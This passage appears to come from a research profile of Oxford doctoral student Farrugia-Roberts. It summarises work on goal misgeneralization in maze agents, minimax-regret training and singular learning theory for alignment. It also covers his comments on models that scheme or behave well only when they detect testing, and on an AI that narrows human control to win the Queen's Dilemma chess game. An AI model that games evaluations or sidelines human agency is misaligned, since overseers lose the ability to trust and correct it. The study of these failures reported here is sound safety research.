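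Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner will do almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but it will fail when the cheese is somewhere else. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, while the true goal is reaching the cheese. They call a maze distinguishing if a policy can achieve the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short on the true goal. Only in these mazes can the mouse earn more reward by looking for the cheese than by going to the corner.

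Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the mazes are distinguishing, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Real training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this one. More generally, the first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the training error, there exists a policy that counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. The theorem does not show whether training will find such a policy, which depends on the solutions the network tends to learn.

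The proposed remedy is to minimise the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, on the mazes where that regret is highest. A second part of the training program, called the adversary, keeps choosing mazes with high regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them, however rare they were at first. Choosing mazes with low returns would not necessarily work, because a maze may have a low return only because the cheese is unreachable. Such a maze has zero regret, since no policy could do better.

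By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment, whatever mix of mazes it faces. Because the agent sees the whole maze, an ideal policy could act optimally in every maze and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in its worst maze, and therefore on average over any collection of mazes. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy can avoid.

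This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Training must come close to solving the minimax problem, and the adversary must be able to produce the kinds of situations that will occur after deployment. The reward function must also be correct in the rare situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in practice.

They tested the idea in three small grid worlds. The first was the cheese maze, and in the second, the proxy goal was a dish on which the cheese usually sat. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The training mazes for this third world mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time collecting extra ones. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten,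 with runs at zero and 100% for comparison.

Standard training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key worlds unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had found in 2022 that 2% prevented the problem in a modified video game, but they had not tested smaller percentages above zero.

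Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with two existing kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores high-regret mazes and replays them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also creates similar mazes by randomly editing stored ones. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, where standard training failed, and some worked at lower shares. When given the exact best possible return for each maze, ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000.

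That knowledge came from an algorithm written for these particular mazes, and no such algorithm exists for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to treat the agent's best return so far in a maze as the best possible, which can badly underestimate regret. Suppose the best possible return is 3 but the mouse has never got more than 1, which is also its current average. The estimated regret is then 0 instead of 2, so the adversary has no basis for choosing that maze. In the key world, where the agent rarely succeeds in the distinguishing mazes by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

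The main versions of both adversaries failed when the training mazes included no distinguishing ones, because neither could create any. Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could introduce distinguishing mazes, prevented misgeneralization even then.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the approach should suit more capable AI, because more capable systems would also be better adversaries, able to find or invent rare situations where an agent goes wrong. It is plausible that they would be better at finding such situations, but a better adversary does not fix a faulty reward function. If the reward is wrong in some rare situation, an agent that does what its designers wanted there will have high regret, and the adversary will keep returning to that situation until the agent stops behaving as they wanted.

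## Doctoral research at Oxford and public views on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Farrugia-Roberts is a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. His degree runs from 2024 to 2027, according to his Manifund profile. On his department page, he describes his main interest as the foundations of intelligence, learning and computation, and calls himself "still very much a student in these topics".

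Soon after he arrived, he started an AI safety reading group with other Oxford students. He also wrote "Hi, JAX!" (2026), an introductory course for deep learning researchers on JAX, a software library for training neural networks. In a recent Manifund comment, he says he is steering the development of introductory SLT material with Iliad, an organisation that runs a fellowship for alignment researchers. He had hoped to meet the need for such material with his unwritten 2023 review.

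### The case for understanding how data shapes models

Much of his recent research fits a programme that he and seven colleagues set out in a February 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes the structure inside a network, and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations. Farrugia-Roberts, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Hoogland were equal first authors.

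Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers today align language models mostly by choosing what the models learn from, such as examples of good answers or people's preferences between two answers. This affects a model's internal structure only indirectly, through steps developers don't understand. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that testing alone cannot show that a widely deployed, general system is safe.

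They also argue that flawless data might not be enough, even if the aligned behaviour is the single best solution. By the free energy formula, if the aligned behaviour's loss is lower than a shortcut's by 0.001 but its LLC is higher by 50, a Bayesian learner still favours the shortcut until it has seen about 670,000 data points. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that gets most cases right could well be simpler than one that captures those values fully. Engineers who compress a trained model to run it on a phone trade some accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

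Some simple patterns are also dangerous in themselves. Acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, so a model could learn to do it from many kinds of data. Safety training may be shallow, since other researchers have found it easy to undo. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two responses. One is to give interpretability a mathematical foundation. The other, which they call patterning, is to learn which patterns in the data produce which behaviour, so that developers can choose data deliberately.

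A serious objection is that trial and error may be enough for alignment, since deep learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early ones without much theory, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is a reasonable argument for wanting a theory, but it does not show that a theory of deep learning will arrive in time or that SLT is the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding needed for safety may prove intractable.

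A later experiment gives the objection some support. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and their approach lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. They did not need to explain what changed inside the models to get this result. Both sides can cite it, though. It confirms that data shapes a model's dispositions, but the improvement was measured by tests, and a model that passed them for the wrong reasons would get the same score.

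### Stages in reinforcement learning

Watanabe's theory is about learning to predict from data that the learner does not influence. A reinforcement learning agent partly creates its own data through its actions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues named this as a further challenge. Elliott and colleagues addressed it in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, posted in January 2026 and revised in November. Farrugia-Roberts was at Oxford, and the other four authors, including Murfet, were at Timaeus.

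They replaced the loss with regret, so in their version of Bayesian learning, a policy's weight shrinks exponentially with its average regret. After 100 runs, a policy with an average regret of 0.05 has e⁻⁵, or about 1/150, of the weight of an equally simple policy with no regret.

The recorded runs may come from earlier versions of the agent, so Elliott and colleagues adjust for how likely the policy under consideration would have been to produce them. If the old policy had a 50% chance of choosing the recorded actions and the new one has a 90% chance, the run counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. The environment's own probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so nobody has to know them. With these changes, they proved that the free energy formula still holds:

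free energy ≈ n × average regret + λ log n.

The theorem assumes that no run can do better than the best expected return from its starting point. This is true in an environment without chance if the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails if the best option is a gamble that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, because a lucky run returns 10 when the expected return is 5. Many realistic environments involve chance, and Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem to them will take new techniques. A further mathematical condition must hold for a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

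The formula suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, the team simplified the cheese maze from the minimax regret paper to an open room of 11 by 11 squares. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the team could calculate the regret exactly. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese appeared at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse typically went through three stages.

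| Stage | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, and goes through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed almost level within a stage and dropped quickly between stages, while the LLC rose. Other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in steps, so the rise in the LLC is the new evidence for the theory. The LLC estimates varied considerably between models, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last stage.

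The mouse skipped the second stage when the cheese was at a random location in at least 60% of episodes and the discount factor was 0.99, which meant that delay reduced its reward only slightly. In the last stage, the LLC slowly fell again although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, apparently because training had produced simpler ways to implement the same policy.

A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have a mouse that goes to the corner and often ignores the cheese, which is goal misgeneralization. Elliott and colleagues suggest that an early policy may be a different algorithm from the final one, not a rough version of it as is commonly assumed, and that it may persist because it is simpler. That would be a problem for safety guarantees that only require training to get close to an optimal policy, since a simple and harmful policy might be close enough. The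 evidence so far comes from one toy environment, and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is unresolved here too.

### Tasks that change during training

Language models also learn from shifting data, because developers train them in several phases. *Temporal Task Diversity* (May 2026) examined how such shifts affect small transformers. Afiq Abdillah Effiezal Aswadi, Oliver Britton and Ross Baker contributed equally, and Farrugia-Roberts was the last author. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper on its website.

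They used the linear regression problems from Farrugia-Roberts's earlier work with Carroll, in which transformers memorise the tasks if there are fewer than some threshold number and learn ridge regression if there are more. This time, they let the tasks change during training. In one version, every task drifted slightly at each step. In the other, new tasks replaced old ones at random moments, up to 999 times for each task. They trained eight-layer transformers for 524,000 steps with between 2 and 4,096 tasks at a time, and repeated each setting seven times.

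Transformers needed fewer tasks to generalise when the tasks changed faster. With 32 tasks, they memorised if the tasks were fixed or drifted slowly, but behaved more like ridge regression if the tasks drifted faster. When there were too few tasks for them to generalise, they kept memorising the current tasks and kept up with the changes for hundreds of thousands of steps.

The team also checked which tasks a model's predictions favored before it was given any examples. They had the model generate a sequence of 64 examples, inferred the task that best explained it, and repeated this 5,000 times. The inferred tasks closely matched the current ones when the drift was slow, but at the fastest drift they matched the whole range of tasks that could occur over time. This part of the study used one training run per setting.

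Many of the transformers kept memorising their current tasks, which rules out two obvious explanations. The first is that the transformer acts like a Bayesian learner that weighs all the data it has trained on. Such a learner ignores the order of the data, and over a long enough period the changing tasks cover the same range as an unlimited supply of new ones, so it should always end up with ridge regression. The second is that only the total number of tasks matters. A model that trains on 16 tasks at a time, each with 100 successive versions, trains on 1,600 tasks in all. Many models memorised their current tasks even though their total was above the threshold for unchanging tasks.

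Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues could not decide between two other explanations. Neural networks tend to forget old data, so perhaps only the number of recent tasks matters. Alternatively, training may favour stable solutions, because a network has to keep relearning the tasks it memorises, while every new batch reinforces a general method. In their experiments, faster change always meant more recent tasks, so the results fit both explanations. They suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would make memorisation unstable without raising the number of recent tasks above the size of the pool.

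The failure of the Bayesian explanation is awkward for the wider research programme. Carroll and colleagues had used Bayesian reasoning to explain why transformers switch between the same two methods, and the learner in Elliott and colleagues' theorem also gives the same answer regardless of the order of its data. Ignoring that order may be harmless while the environment stays the same, but when the environment changes, the theory probably needs some way to represent forgetting or a preference for stability.

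Training was unstable with only two tasks and the fastest drift in the main experiments, and none of those runs converged on either method. Seven other individual runs also failed, and the team replaced them with new ones.

### Structure and scale

Researchers have known for years that a neural network's performance improves predictably with more data, computation or weights, and they have also found recognisable structures inside trained networks. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (June 2026), Farrugia-Roberts proposes that performance improves predictably because internal structure does. He is the sole author, and he acknowledges help from two versions of Anthropic's model Claude with the experiments and plots.

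To test the idea, he needed a network whose internal structure he could measure. He trained small transformers, with about 142,000 weights, to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol (here A, B or C) with each move. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking how likely each hidden state is, for example 70%, 20% and 10%. With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points that occur form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues had already found this pattern inside trained transformers.

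Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Throughout training, he measured how much worse the predictions were than the best possible ones. He also measured how accurately a linear formula could recover the correct probabilities from the activity in the network's last layer. Both errors fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in training cut the error by about the same factor.

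He trained one more transformer for 100 million steps. The error in the internal probabilities fell for about 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off. This may be because a transformer of this size cannot represent the ideal probabilities exactly, so it approaches a slightly different set that it can represent and comes closest to the ideal on the way. For example, if a point moves along a line from 1 towards 0 and the ideal is at 0.1, the squared error falls to zero as the point passes 0.1, then rises and levels off near 0.01. Farrugia-Roberts thought of this explanation after he saw the error rise but before it seemed to level off, so the explanation did predict the levelling off. However, when he fitted a simple version of it, the fit did not match the measured values.

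He presents the link between structure and performance only as a correlation. That caution is right, because almost any two things that improve during training will be correlated. To show that better internal probabilities cause better predictions, one would have to change those probabilities directly and measure the effect on the predictions. He varied only the length of training and left the size of the network for future work.

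### Views on AI risk, evaluations and human agency

Farrugia-Roberts has also written about AI risk as sole author, mostly in short pieces. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, he argues that human intelligence is foundational to society, so advanced AI could affect society just as deeply. He sees possible outcomes "ranging from enormous benefits to outright extinction", depending on how people design the systems, but gives no probabilities or timeline.

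Farrugia-Roberts warns that AI systems whose goals are incompatible with human ones could act against people. He thinks the risk is greater when goals emerge unexpectedly in training, which is the focus of his research. He plans to find a reliable way to tell from a system's behaviour whether it has goals, and to identify the mechanisms inside the system that produce them.

His comments on the forum LessWrong, also undated here, are more argumentative. One is about models that behave well because they can tell that someone is testing them. He was answering a post that suggested training models to disregard the consequences of how evaluators might judge their behaviour. Farrugia-Roberts replied that this seemed to restate the goal, although he allowed that he might be missing something. He argued that many evaluations exist because developers cannot trust a model not to scheme. An evaluation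 that only works on models that don't scheme is no use for that purpose, and developers who already had such a model would not need the evaluation. He made an exception for tests of something unrelated to scheming.

This is a good argument against relying on such training to make an evaluation trustworthy. The training could still be worth doing as one precaution among several, as long as developers have an independent way to catch the models on which it fails.

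Another comment is about human control. In *The Queen's Dilemma*, Murfet imagines a human and an AI playing chess on the same side. The human can move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI has been told by the human to put winning above all else. If the human is the weaker player, the AI can improve their chances by arranging the board so that the human's moves hardly matter. Murfet concludes that even perfectly aligned systems might come to restrict human agency.

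Farrugia-Roberts objected that the human in the story evidently wants to play as well as to win. An AI that truly pursued the human's goals would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to leave the human some control. But if "winning" already includes the control the human wants, there is nothing to worry about when the AI plays to win. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the dilemma a "subtle alignment failure", which is closer to Farrugia-Roberts's reading than to Murfet's original.

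He also considered an AI that is not perfectly aligned and cares only about winning. The human could then threaten to play badly unless the AI shares control. The AI would have to negotiate or make the queen useless, which would leave it facing a full-strength opponent without its best piece. The human can bargain this way only while they have something the AI needs. Outside the game, an AI that could manage without human help would have much less reason to negotiate, and people may not be able to tell whether its alignment is perfect or only close.

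In another comment, he questioned a claim that W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, implies fundamental limits on human control of more capable systems. In the simplest version of the law, a disturber has D moves that lead to different outcomes and a regulator has R possible responses. The regulator can narrow the outcomes to D/R at best, so 12 moves and 3 responses leave at least 4 outcomes. Farrugia-Roberts found the idea appealing but asked why a more capable system should count as one with more moves, as the claim about AI requires.
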